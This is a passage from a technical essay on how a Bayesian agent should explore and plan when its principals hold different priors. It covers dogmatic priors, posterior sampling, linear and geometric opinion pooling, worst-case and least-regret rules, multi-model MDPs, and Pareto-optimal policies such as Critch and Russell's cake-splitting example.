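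The index rises as the agent becomes more patient. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) shows that, when rewards follow a normal distribution, a very patient agent's index is close to an upper quantile of its posterior for the average reward. Such an agent judges an action by the highest average reward it still finds plausible. Success rates are not normal, but patience raises the index for them too. Under Bob's prior, the probability that the success rate is above one half is 3/16, so a patient enough agent with his prior would try the risky route.

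### Incomplete learning

A patient agent may still settle on the wrong action. Economists call this *incomplete learning*, and *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) traces the idea to work by Rothschild in 1974. He studied whether a seller who always sets prices optimally eventually learns what demand is like. A seller who discounts the future and chooses from a finite list of prices will not, in general, do so.

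Harrison and colleagues study a seller who knows that one of two demand models is true. In one of their examples, a customer offered price p buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first model and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. At a price of 1, both models give a probability of 0.5, so neither a sale nor a refusal gives any evidence about which is true. A seller who assigns probability 2/3 to the second model and considers only the expected revenue from the next customer will charge 1 forever, although the best price is about 0.78 under the first model and 1.33 under the second.

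A seller who starts with a probability of 1/3 would charge about 0.86, where the models' predictions differ, and would learn something from each customer. So a prior can stop the evidence even without pessimism about an untried action. The second seller could still fail to learn which model is true, because Harrison and colleagues show that prices under this short-sighted policy can converge to the uninformative one. A seller who always chooses prices where the two models' predictions differ by at least a fixed amount will find the truth exponentially fast. Two modified versions of the short-sighted policy also keep the total expected loss below a fixed bound, however many customers arrive.

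Whether incomplete learning is a fault depends on the objective. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, contrasts researchers who put identifying the better option ahead of any rewards lost along the way with those who trade the two off. For the second group, the horizon or the discount factor determines how much reward is worth giving up to learn more. By the second group's standard, Bob's agent makes no mistake with three deliveries, given his prior.

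Things are worse if the prior rules out the truth, because the agent's actions then also affect which wrong belief it ends up with. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, show that the agent can only settle on an action that satisfies a version of Berk–Nash equilibrium, meaning that the action is optimal under the beliefs that best fit the data it produces. There may be several such equilibria, and for any that meets a strict form of the condition, some starting beliefs make the agent almost certain to settle there.

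### Dogmatic priors

Under Bob's Beta(2,4) prior, the agent will try the risky route if enough deliveries remain, but under some other priors it never will, even though they rule nothing out. Suppose Bob gives probability 0.6 to a single trip by the risky route getting the company banned from every road, with a reward of 0 ever after. If there is no ban, the agent can get a reward of at most 1 per delivery. Trying the risky route is therefore worth at most 0.4 per delivery on average, while the safe route is worth 0.5. The agent will never try the risky route, however many deliveries remain, so Bob's probability will stay at 0.6.

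*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves a general version of this for AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Hutter. AIXI maximises expected discounted reward under a *universal prior*, which gives positive probability to every computable environment. Even a prior this broad does not guarantee that the agent learns everything it could.

Their construction starts from any computable policy π, such as "always take the safe route", and any universal prior. Let ξ be the overall forecast that this prior implies, and let ε be a small positive number. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure from π. The *dogmatic prior* mixes the two:

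ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The weights do not add to 1 because the theory allows the total probability to be less than 1. The missing probability can be read as the chance that the environment ends. ν and ξ give the same probability to everything the agent sees while it follows π. Bayes' rule therefore never changes their relative weights, which are 1/(1+ε) for ν and ε/(1+ε) for ξ.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is a weighted average of them. Departing from π is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it is worth at most ε/(1+ε) to the agent, which is less than ε. If the agent expects more than ε from following π, then π's next action is the only optimal one, so the agent will depart from π only when it expects almost nothing from following it.

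π can be a very poor policy. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, where π gets every third bit right. The dogmatic agent sticks to π and scores 1/3, while guessing at random would score 1/2. In a bandit problem, the agent can get stuck on any arm that pays something. Leike and Hutter say that the problem affects Bayesian reinforcement learning agents generally, if we allow any reweighting of the prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that don't contain their own mixture. It pairs each environment with a copy that punishes departures from π, and gives the copy far more weight.

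Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic prior unnatural, but they find it hard to say what a natural one would be. A universal prior usually comes from a choice of programming language, with more probability for environments that have shorter programs. The language behind the dogmatic prior can run an ordinary language's programs with only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or 10 bits for ε = 0.001. Requiring short translations to and from some reference language would exclude extreme cases, but which priors it excluded would depend on the reference language.

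Comparing the policies' performance does not show that Bob's dogma is a mistake either. Leike and Hutter prove that no policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. For any policy and any rival, some environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival. We can call his dogma a mistake only by relying on some other prior, such as Alice's.

The result has limits. The agent still learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, so the dogma protects only beliefs about actions it doesn't take. An agent that cares only about the next reward succeeds at predicting sequences, since threats about the future don't affect it. Bayes-optimal agents also learn to act optimally in fully observed environments where they can always return to any state, if their planning horizon grows without bound. Bob's dogma would not last in such an environment,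 because it depends on one mistake being irreversible.

### Sampling from the posterior

A common remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own expected reward justifies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names *posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling, as a way to alleviate AIXI's problem. The agent draws one model of the environment at random from its posterior, instead of averaging over all the models it considers possible. It acts as if that model were true for a while, then draws again.

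With Bob's Beta(2,4) prior, the agent draws a success rate before each delivery and takes the risky route if the rate is above one half. Until the first try, this happens with probability 3/16 on each delivery, so on average the first try comes on the fifth or sixth. The chance that the agent makes 20 deliveries without trying the risky route is only 1.6%, whereas the optimal policy for Bob's prior would never try it in so short a run. With Alice's prior, the chance of trying it on the first delivery is 13/16. The priors still affect when the evidence arrives, but neither prevents it from arriving.

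Recent work asks how well this method performs under different priors. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, consider K episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions. They measure *regret*, the total expected reward that the agent loses compared with someone who knows the true dynamics. For any prior, they show that regret grows no faster than

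√(S · A · H³ · K)

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as K grows. The average loss per episode therefore falls roughly as 1/√K, and no method can guarantee a better rate for every prior. Earlier proofs either gave a looser bound or restricted the prior, for example by requiring beliefs about different states and actions to be independent. Goo and Hong allow any correlations, so what the agent sees on one route may change its beliefs about another.

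The bound holds for any prior, but it averages regret over environments drawn from the agent's own prior. If that prior gives only probability δ to a set of environments that includes the true one, the average regret over that set could be as much as 1/δ times the bound. If the agent samples from Bob's prior, Alice may expect much more regret than Bob does, and the theorem does not determine how much more. The theorem also assumes that each episode starts afresh, so no mistake can lose more than one episode's reward.

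Bob's fear of a ban violates that assumption. An agent that samples from this prior will sometimes draw a model without a ban, so it will eventually take the risky route. If there is no ban, taking the route frees the agent from the dogma. If there is one, which Bob considers more likely, the agent loses everything. Leike and Hutter raise the same concern about another exploring agent, which must take actions it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

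Another remedy is to give the agent a bonus reward for gaining information. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse bonuses equal to the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics. They prove that these bonuses fade to zero as the agent becomes certain, so they don't permanently distort its choices. A first trip by the risky route would yield about 0.11 bits of information under either Alice's prior or Bob's, because the two are mirror images. To offset the expected loss of 1/6, Bob's agent would need a bonus of about 1.5 units of reward per bit. But the remedy becomes weaker as the prior becomes more dogmatic. If Bob were 99.9% sure of the ban, finding out whether it was real would yield only about 0.01 bits.

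### Who wants the experiment?

Alice and Bob each expect trips by the risky route to persuade the other, so both might agree to an experiment. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) prove the general result in *Information Validates the Prior*. They add that neither person expects the other's estimate, on average, to move past their own. Both also expect a more informative experiment to leave a smaller gap between their estimates.

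For a fixed number n of trips by the risky route, Alice's expectation of Bob's later forecast is

(1 − α) · 1/3 + α · 2/3, where α = n/(6 + n)

Alice expects one trip to raise Bob's forecast to 0.38 on average, and six trips to raise it to 0.5. Bob expects the same trips to lower Alice's forecast by equal amounts. Both can look forward to the results, although they can't both be right.

The theorem requires one person to be more optimistic throughout, meaning that the ratio of their prior to the other's rises steadily with the unknown number, as the ratio of Alice's prior to Bob's does with θ. It also requires that higher observations point to higher values under probabilities that both people accept. This excludes the bridge sensor that Bob thought was wired backwards.

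Kartik and colleagues give a three-state example in which observations have no such order. Suppose Alice is sure the road is good, Bob is sure it is either middling or bad, and a test reports only whether it is middling. Alice expects the report "not middling", from which Bob will conclude that the road is bad, so she expects the test to move him further from her view. The result still holds if both give a tiny probability to the possibilities they had excluded.

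When both conditions hold, Alice and Bob agree that an experiment would reduce their disagreement, but they may disagree about its value. Suppose the agent could make three test drives on the risky route before any deliveries, and Bob would then choose one route for all of them. He would switch to the risky route only if all three drives succeeded. He gives this a probability of 1/14 and would then expect to gain 1/18 per delivery, so the test drives are worth about 0.004 per delivery to him. Alice gives three successes a probability of 0.36 and would then expect a gain of 0.28, so the drives are worth about 0.1 per delivery to her, exactly 25 times as much. If Alice were choosing the route, the two values would be reversed. The principal who doesn't control the route values the experiment more because they think it is more likely to change the other's mind and expect a larger gain if it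 does.

The difference grows if the experiment uses up real deliveries. Bob expects to lose 0.5 in total on three trial trips. If he had to commit to one route afterwards, the trial would be worthwhile to him only if more than 126 deliveries followed. (His figure of 32 is much lower because the policy behind it can stop after one failure.) Alice expects to gain 0.5 from the trial trips alone. They may therefore disagree about whether to explore even though they have the same aim and both expect the results to bring their beliefs closer together. Observations can also be valuable because they settle a bet between the principals, as in the policy, discussed later, that both would accept in advance.

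Principals with different aims may prefer less informative evidence. Suppose Bob collects a toll on the risky route and earns more the higher Alice's forecast is. He thinks she is too optimistic, so he expects any evidence to lower her forecast, and more informative evidence to lower it further. He would therefore want the agent to learn as little as possible about the road. Kartik and colleagues conclude that, in persuasion generally, someone who benefits from another person's high estimate, and thinks it too high, prefers the less informative experiment.

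## Combining several priors into one belief

If the agent plans with Bob's prior, it stays on the safe route for any short run of deliveries, whereas if it plans with Alice's, it takes the risky route at once. An agent that works for both must take account of both priors. Alice and Bob still have the same aim here, so only their beliefs need combining. The agent can merge the two priors into one, which statisticians call *pooling*, and then plan like any other Bayesian. Or it can keep them separate and look for a policy that does acceptably well under each.

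### Averaging the priors

*Linear pooling* takes a weighted average:

p(θ) = w₁p₁(θ) + w₂p₂(θ)

The weights are nonnegative and add to 1. With equal weights, the pooled prior gives the first trip by the risky route a 1/2 chance of success, halfway between Alice's 2/3 and Bob's 1/3.

Suppose the agent observes the ten trips from before, with eight successes and two failures. If it pools the priors before the first trip and then updates, its forecast for the next trip is 0.731. If it lets Alice and Bob update separately and then averages their posteriors, the forecast is (0.75 + 0.625)/2 = 0.6875. The data and the formula are the same, so the difference comes from the order of pooling and updating.

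To find the source of the gap, apply Bayes' rule to the pooled prior. The result is again a mixture of Alice's posterior and Bob's, but the weights have moved. If mᵢ is principal i's predictive probability for the record, the new weights are

wᵢ′ = wᵢmᵢ / (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂)

Alice's predictive probability was 5.5 times Bob's, so her weight rises from 0.5 to 0.846 and his falls to 0.154. The forecast is then 0.846 · 0.75 + 0.154 · 0.625 = 0.731. Averaging the two posteriors with the original weights does not account for Alice's better predictions of the trips.

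With a safe route that pays 0.5, the gap doesn't change the choice, but with one that pays 0.7 it does. An agent that pools the priors at the start will plan to take the risky route if eight of the first ten trips succeed. If eight do succeed and the agent then averages the posteriors, it values the risky route at 0.6875 and takes the safe route, contrary to its plan.

*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) gives an example in which this kind of inconsistency reverses a decision. Two gentlemen are considering a duel. Either the first is stronger, the second is stronger, or the second has a better weapon. The first man gives these states probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70, so the averages are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. Both then learn that the second man's weapon is no better. Updating the averaged belief by Bayes' rule gives the first state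 a probability of 0.83, but averaging the two men's updated beliefs gives 0.72. With the utilities Dietrich assigns to the pair, they should fight at 0.83 but not at 0.72.

Dietrich notes that letting the weights depend on the current opinions doesn't solve this problem unless one person gets all the weight. This is compatible with the calculation above, because the weights 0.846 and 0.154 depend on more than current opinions. Two other people could hold Beta(12,4) and Beta(10,6) before seeing any trips, and an agent with no reason to favour either should then give them equal weight. To pool linearly and stay consistent, the agent has to pool once, at the start, and keep track of the weights as they change.

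### Multiplying the priors

*Geometric pooling* multiplies the priors, after raising each to the power of its weight:

p(θ) ∝ p₁(θ)^w₁ · p₂(θ)^w₂

For Beta priors this amounts to averaging the tallies. Beta(4,2) and Beta(2,4) give Beta(3,3), and the ten trips turn that into Beta(11,5), with a mean of 11/16, or 0.6875. If Alice and Bob update first, the agent pools Beta(12,4) and Beta(10,6) and again gets Beta(11,5). (The mean equals the average of the two posterior means only because Alice's and Bob's priors are equally firm.)

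A pooling formula is *externally Bayesian* if updating every prior on a shared likelihood and then pooling always gives the same result as pooling and then updating. Dietrich traces the condition to Madansky in 1964. Geometric pooling satisfies it because multiplying each prior by the same likelihood L(θ) multiplies the pool by L(θ)^w₁ · L(θ)^w₂, which equals L(θ) since the weights add to 1.

Dietrich also proves a converse. With at least three possible states, geometric pooling is the only continuous rule that commutes with learning an event and leaves a unanimous opinion unchanged. Two states are an exception because learning an event that rules one out leaves only the other, so everyone then agrees.

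The drawback is that the agent never learns which principal predicts better. Bob's prior keeps half of the weight in the formula however badly it predicts, although growing evidence will usually outweigh both priors eventually.

The firmness of each prior also affects the geometric pool's forecast. Carol, whose prior is Beta(40,20), disagrees with Bob about the first trip by as much as Alice does, and a linear pool with equal weights gives a forecast of 1/2 for either pair. But the geometric pool of Carol's and Bob's priors is Beta(21,12), which gives a forecast of 0.64. Carol has more influence because her prior is firmer, so a principal who knew the formula would have a reason to exaggerate their confidence.

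The linear pool also leaves more uncertainty about θ than the geometric pool. Both give the first trip a 1/2 chance of success, but the standard deviation of θ is 0.24 under the linear pool and 0.19 under the geometric one. The linear pool keeps the disagreement between Alice and Bob as uncertainty about which of them is right. One success therefore raises its forecast to 0.62, compared with 0.57 for the geometric pool, so an experiment is worth more under the linear pool. With two deliveries to make, trying the risky route first gains 0.060 under the linear pool and 0.036 under the geometric pool. An agent using either pool would try it, but an agent with Bob's prior would not.

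### Zeros and groupings

Geometric pooling multiplies the priors, so the pooled prior gives zero probability to anything that one principal rules out. If Bob is sure that the risky route succeeds at most half the time, the agent's forecast will never rise above 0.5, even if the true rate is 0.8. The same mistake does little harm under linear pooling. After eight successes in ten attempts, Alice's share of the mixture would already be about 0.97, and with more attempts the forecast would approach 0.8.

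If each principal rules out every state the other thinks possible, the geometric pool is undefined. Dietrich excludes such cases by assuming that there is at least one state that everyone considers possible. He argues that some state is true and no rational person would have ruled it out. That is reasonable for ideal reasoners, but an agent that uses its principals' stated priors may well receive a zero probability that someone entered for convenience.

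Geometric pooling also depends on how the agent groups events. Suppose the road may be clear, flooded or blocked by snow. Alice's probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and Bob's are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the agent considers only whether the road is clear, it pools 0.5 with 0.5 and gets 0.5. If it pools all three possibilities, the geometric means are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, and normalizing them gives a probability of 0.56 that the road is clear. The agent is then more optimistic than either Alice or Bob because they disagree about why the road might be closed.

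Linear pooling gives 0.5 under both groupings, and Dietrich considers this robustness the main argument for it. But he notes that an ideal agent would describe the world in full detail from the start and never need to regroup. He also notes that even linear pooling isn't robust for real people, because someone asked to think about snow and flooding separately tends to revise their estimate of how likely the road is to be clear. The second point seems more serious for an agent with several human principals, because the designer's list of possibilities can change what the principals report before any formula combines their beliefs.

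### Treating a prior as evidence

Neither formula asks why Alice is optimistic. An agent with its own prior could treat the principals' opinions as data, just as it treats the results of trips. Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, works through the case of Raquel, who gives a proposition S probability r and then learns that her peer Quassim gives it q. By Bayes' rule, her new probability is

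P(S | q) = r · f(q | S) / g(q)

Here g(q) is the density Raquel gave to Quassim holding opinion q, and f(q | S) is the density she gives to it conditional on S. To use this formula, she needs a view about how Quassim's opinions relate to the facts.

Linear pooling turns out to be a special case. Building on a result by Genest and Schervish from 1985, Romeijn shows that Raquel's new probability equals wq + (1−w)r exactly when

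f(q | S) = g(q) · (1 − w + wq/r)

with a matching formula for the case where S is false. It follows that Raquel must expect Quassim's opinion to equal her own on average. An agent that starts at even odds and knows Alice to be an optimist does not expect this, so it would be wrong to average its opinion with hers.

Under some modelling assumptions, Romeijn also interprets the weight w as the probability that the other person endorses S when it is true minus the probability that they endorse it when it is false. Suppose the agent gives a bridge a 0.5 chance of being sound and asks Alice for a yes or no. If she says yes for 80% of sound bridges and 20% of unsound ones, the weight is 0.6. Her "yes" then raises the agent's probability that the bridge is sound to 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.8, and Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The agent could estimate such a weight from her record, which is an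 advantage over a weight that merely expresses trust.

In the route example, the agent's conclusion should depend on where the two priors came from. Suppose the agent starts from the flat prior, Beta(1,1). If Alice's and Bob's priors each summarize four real trips, like the private tosses in Aumann's example, the agent should add all eight trips to its own tally. This gives Beta(5,5) and, after the ten new trips, a forecast of 13/20, or 0.65. If the priors instead reflect temperaments that Alice and Bob got from genes unrelated to roads, as in Hanson's example, the agent should ignore both, and its forecast is 9/12, or 0.75. Counting each of the eight trips as half a trip gives Beta(3,3), the geometric pool. An agent with a flat prior would therefore arrive at geometric pooling if it treated its principals' opinions as evidence but gave them half the weight of its own observations.

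The agent must also decide how far the opinions depend on each other. If Alice's and Bob's counts both include the same two trips, one a success and one a failure, the agent should count those trips only once. It then gets Beta(4,4) and a later forecast of 0.667. Linear pooling has no way to include this kind of information. Romeijn shows how to rebuild a linear pool of several opinions as a series of Bayesian updates, but the effect of each opinion then depends on which others the agent has already heard.

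He also reports an odd result by Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera. If a decision maker and her experts start from a common prior and only the experts then gather evidence, a linear pool must give her opinion a weight of zero or less. Presumably this is because the experts' opinions already contain her prior.

This approach resolves more questions than pooling does, but it requires much more input. The agent needs its own prior about the road and another about its principals' reliability, and the principals may dispute both. If Alice and Bob disagree about the road, they may well also disagree about how much the agent should trust Alice.

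### Worst cases and regrets

An agent can avoid deciding how credible each principal is by keeping their priors separate. Let Vᵢ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under principal i's prior. The *worst-case* rule picks the policy that maximises the smaller of V₁(π) and V₂(π). For one delivery, the agent takes the safe route, because the risky one has an expected reward of only 1/3 under Bob's prior.

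With more deliveries, the worst-case agent behaves as if it worked for Bob alone, even though the rule was meant to avoid favouring anyone's prior. The policy that is best under Bob's prior has an even higher value under Alice's, so Bob's valuation of it is the lower of the two, and no other policy would raise that valuation. The agent therefore tries the risky route only when at least 32 deliveries remain. If a third principal were more pessimistic than Bob, the agent would follow that principal's prior instead, for the same reason.

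This is an instance of a general result. *An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin, 2026) surveys problems in which an agent faces one of several known environments and doesn't know which. For goals such as reaching a target, the best worst-case value equals the value of the problem under the least favourable mixture of the environments. The same minimax argument also applies to total reward over a fixed number of deliveries. In the route example, the least favourable mixture gives Bob's prior all the weight.

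In other problems, the least favourable mixture includes several priors, and the agent may have to randomise. In one of Raskin's examples, one action reaches the goal in the first environment and another reaches it in the second. Either action alone has a worst-case value of 0, but choosing between them by coin toss succeeds half the time in each environment. Under a fixed mixture, the agent would gain nothing from tossing the coin.

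An older approach, the *robust* Markov decision process, lets an imaginary adversary choose the transition probabilities from a set of candidates at each step. Raskin points out that the agent then cannot learn which environment it is in, because there is no lasting fact to learn. This model would be a strange way to represent Alice and Bob, who disagree about a road that stays the same.

The *least-regret* rule compares each policy with the best that each principal thinks possible. It minimises the largest value, over the principals, of

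Vᵢ(πᵢ*) − Vᵢ(π)

where πᵢ* is the best policy by principal i's prior. For one delivery, taking the risky route costs 1/6 by Bob's prior and nothing by Alice's, and taking the safe route does the reverse. If the agent tosses a coin, each principal thinks it loses 1/12, and no other policy has a lower maximum.

This rule encourages experiments that the worst-case rule would forbid. Over three deliveries, the agent could take the risky route until its first failure and then switch to the safe one. Alice thinks this plan falls 0.07 short of her best policy, and Bob thinks it falls 0.19 short of his. Committing to either route throughout would fall 0.5 short in one principal's view.

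The rule's weakness is that options the agent doesn't take can change its choice. If it must pick one route outright for a single delivery, the risky and safe routes tie. If a ferry that Alice values at 0.9 and Bob at 0 is added, the largest regret is 0.23 for the risky route, 0.4 for the safe one and 0.5 for the ferry. The agent then takes the risky route, even though it has learned nothing new about either road.

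### The rules compared

This table shows each rule's choice for a single delivery, first with no evidence and then after eight successes in ten. The last column shows how the rules differ when the decision is closer. The worst-case and regret rules use Alice's and Bob's separate posteriors.

| Rule | Before any trips | After 8 successes in 10 | Same record, safe route pays 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
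| Linear pool, then update | Tie (0.5) | Risky (0.731) | Risky |
| Geometric pool | Tie (0.5) | Risky (0.688) | Safe |
| Both priors as full evidence | Tie (0.5) | Risky (0.65) | Safe |
| Worst case | Safe (0.333) | Risky (0.625) | Safe |
| Least regret | Coin toss | Risky | Risky with probability 0.4 |

In the last column, only the agent using the linear pool takes the risky route with probability 1, because it has shifted weight to Alice. The worst-case agent still takes Bob's beliefs into account, although his prior predicted the ten trips much less well than Alice's. When it applies the worst-case rule afresh to the posteriors, it ignores how well each principal's prior predicted the trips.

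An agent that instead chooses a worst-case policy before the first trip and keeps to it doesn't always lose that information. Its policy is also optimal for the least favourable mixture, so if that mixture includes both priors, their weights change with the evidence just as they do in a linear pool.

### Several models, one policy

Operations researchers have studied the same problem with whole models of the environment in place of priors. Steimle, Kaufman and Denton (2021), in *Multi-model Markov decision processes*, define a problem with a shared set of states and actions and several models, each with its own transition probabilities and rewards. (Separate rewards matter once the principals want different things.) Each model m has a fixed weight λₘ, and the agent looks for the single policy that maximises

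W(π) = Σₘ λₘ vₘ(π)

where vₘ(π) is the expected reward of π under model m.

The route example fits this form if the state is the tally of successes and failures so far. After s successes in n trips by the risky route, the next trip succeeds with probability (4+s)/(6+n) in Alice's model and (2+s)/(6+n) in Bob's. Maximising the weighted value then amounts to linear pooling, with the λs as the starting weights.

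In the motivating case, from Steimle's doctoral thesis, two respected calculators give conflicting estimates of a patient's risk of heart attack or stroke, and the best treatment plan depends on which one the doctor uses. Steimle lets the weights on the models represent expert judgement, a probability distribution over the models, or indifference between them.

If the agent may use the whole history, the problem is a POMDP in which the true model is hidden, as θ was earlier. But Steimle is more interested in policies that depend only on the current state and the time, because doctors need guidelines they can apply to today's blood pressure reading.

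Such a policy can lose a lot of reward. In one of Steimle's examples, the system passes through a different intermediate state under each of two models, then reaches a shared state where the right action depends on the model. With equal weights, an agent that remembers its path earns 1, while one that looks only at the current state earns 1/2. On randomly generated problems, though, she found at most small differences between the two kinds of policy. They do equally well in the route example because the tally already records everything that affects the weights.

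Both versions are hard to solve. Steimle, crediting Le Tallec for both results, shows that the version with memory is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The version without memory is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) therefore looks for good approximate policies that use only the current state.

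A simpler method is to average the models' parameters and solve the single model that results. Steimle finds that this often comes close to the best weighted value when the models are similar, and less so when they are far apart. In the route example, the averaged chance of success is (3+s)/(6+n), the same forecast that the geometric pool, Beta(3,3), gives. Averaging therefore does not shift weight towards the better predictor.

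The worst-case version is no easier. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) compares how hard it is to plan for one environment and for the worst of several, over a fixed number of steps. When the state is partly hidden, both problems are PSPACE-complete. When the agent sees the state, planning for one environment takes polynomial time, but planning for the worst of several is still PSPACE-complete. A fully observed problem can therefore lose its main computational advantage when the principals disagree about the dynamics.

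Planning is still hard when the agent can use only the latest observation and the time. Bovy and colleagues classify this problem as NP-complete for a single partly hidden environment. For several environments, they show that it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which puts it in a class between NP and PSPACE. Some special cases with several environments are still NP-complete, such as planning when the agent receives no informative observations.

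These results describe the hardest cases, and many of the proofs need a large number of models. Steimle's PSPACE proof, for instance, uses one model for each clause of a logical formula. Planning for two principals may be much easier, but Raskin reports that even with two environments, it is NP-hard to approximate the best chance of reaching a target in an unlimited run. Planning is easier for Alice and Bob's agent, which needs to consider only 5,151 possible tallies for a hundred deliveries.

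## The policy that principals with different priors prefer in advance

So far Alice and Bob have wanted the same thing and disagreed only about the road. If they also want different things, the agent must decide both whose forecasts to use and whose interests to serve. When their beliefs differ, settling these questions separately, by pooling the beliefs and then maximising a sum of the two utilities with fixed weights, can leave both principals worse off than they need be, each judging by their own prior. A policy is *ex ante Pareto optimal* if no other policy is better for one principal and worse for none, each judging by their own prior before the agent starts.

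### Harsanyi's theorem

The argument for fixed weights goes back to Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. In the compact statement that Mongin (1994) gives, the theorem concerns several individuals and a planner who decides for them. All of them, including the planner, rank uncertain prospects by expected utility. Whenever every individual is indifferent between two prospects, the planner is indifferent too. It follows that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant:

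u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + b

The reasoning is short. By the indifference condition, the planner's valuation of a prospect can depend only on the expected utilities it gives the individuals. Tossing a coin between two prospects averages those expected utilities, and it also averages the planner's valuations. A function that preserves averages in this way must be linear, apart from a constant. (The indifference condition alone allows negative weights. To exclude them, the planner must also prefer whatever everyone else prefers.)

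Harsanyi used the theorem to defend utilitarianism. For an agent with several principals, it suggests choosing the weights once and then maximising the weighted sum forever.

The proof assumes that a prospect is the same for everybody, which is true of a lottery with known odds. But "Alice gets the prize if it rains" is a different prospect for two people who disagree about the chance of rain. Pivato, in lecture slides on the theorem, points out that there is often no objective way to assign probabilities. He then gives Mongin's 1995 result that the theorem fails for subjective probabilities unless everyone has the same ones. If beliefs differ, a planner with one probability distribution and one utility function cannot, in general, respect every preference that the individuals share.

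### Dividing a cake of unknown colour

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses a small example to show what goes wrong. Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon see a cake and decide who gets it. It can give the whole cake to either of them or give each of them half. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. The cake will be either red or green. Neither cares which, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

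If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, Alice expects 0.9 · 30 + 0.1 · 0 = 27, and Bob also expects 27 by his own probabilities. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

An agent with fixed weights cannot carry out the bet. Suppose it looks at the cake and then maximises r times Alice's utility plus (1 − r) times Bob's. Giving Alice the cake scores 30r, halving it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r). None of these scores depends on the cake's colour. The agent gives every cake to Bob if r is below 1/3, halves every cake if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives every cake to Alice if r is above 2/3.

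The boundaries r = 1/3 and r = 2/3 need a separate check because the agent could break ties there by colour. At r = 1/3, giving Bob the cake ties with halving it. The agent could then halve a red cake and give Bob a green one, which Alice values at 18 and Bob at 29. But no tied option gives Alice more than half a cake, so she can never expect more than 20. Likewise, Bob can never expect more than 20 at r = 2/3. So under every fixed weighting, at least one of them expects less than the 27 the bet offers.

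Pooling the principals' beliefs about the colour would not help, because the agent sees the colour before it acts.

Alice and Bob gain from the bet only because they disagree. If they gave red the same probability p, the bet would be worth 30p to her and 30(1 − p) to him. These values add up to 30, while the values of two half shares add up to 40, so at least one of them would rather share. Pratt and Zeckhauser note that, in general, strictly risk-averse people who agree on all the probabilities have no mutually advantageous bets.

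### From two problems to one

Critch and Russell then describe every Pareto-optimal policy, for any number of steps. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) gives a slightly cleaner proof of the same result.

Each principal j has a POMDP, which contains the dynamics and observation probabilities that j believes in and j's utility function Uⱼ. The two POMDPs must have the same actions, the same observations and the same finite number of steps, so that any policy for one is also a policy for the other. Their hidden states can differ, so Alice and Bob may even disagree about what sorts of things the world contains. The utility may depend on the whole sequence of states and need not be a sum of rewards.

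Each policy π now has two values, V₁(π) and V₂(π), which are the two principals' expected utilities, each calculated from that principal's own POMDP. We can plot the pair as a point on a graph. If the agent picks one of two policies at random at the start and keeps to it, the result is a point on the line segment between the two policies' points. The achievable points therefore form a convex set. This set is a polygon because a finite problem has finitely many policies that don't randomise.

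A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the polygon's upper-right boundary. Through any such point we can draw a straight line that has the whole polygon on one side. The slope of this line gives nonnegative weights w₁ and w₂, adding to 1, for which the policy maximises

w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π)

Conversely, any policy that maximises this sum with two positive weights is Pareto optimal, because a policy that was better for one principal and no worse for the other would have a larger sum. If Bob's weight is zero, the agent might choose a policy that is worse for him and no better for the other principal. Desai and colleagues use a weaker definition of Pareto optimality that allows this, requiring only that no other policy be better for both principals.

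For the cake, the polygon's upper-right boundary has five corners:

| Alice's starting weight | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | To Bob | To Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 0.05 to 0.18 | Halved | To Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 0.18 to 0.82 | To Alice | To Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 0.82 to 0.95 | To Alice | Halved | 29 | 18 |
| Above 0.95 | To Alice | To Alice | 30 | 0 |

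Always halving the cake gives the point (20, 20), which is inside the polygon, so no weights would ever lead to it.

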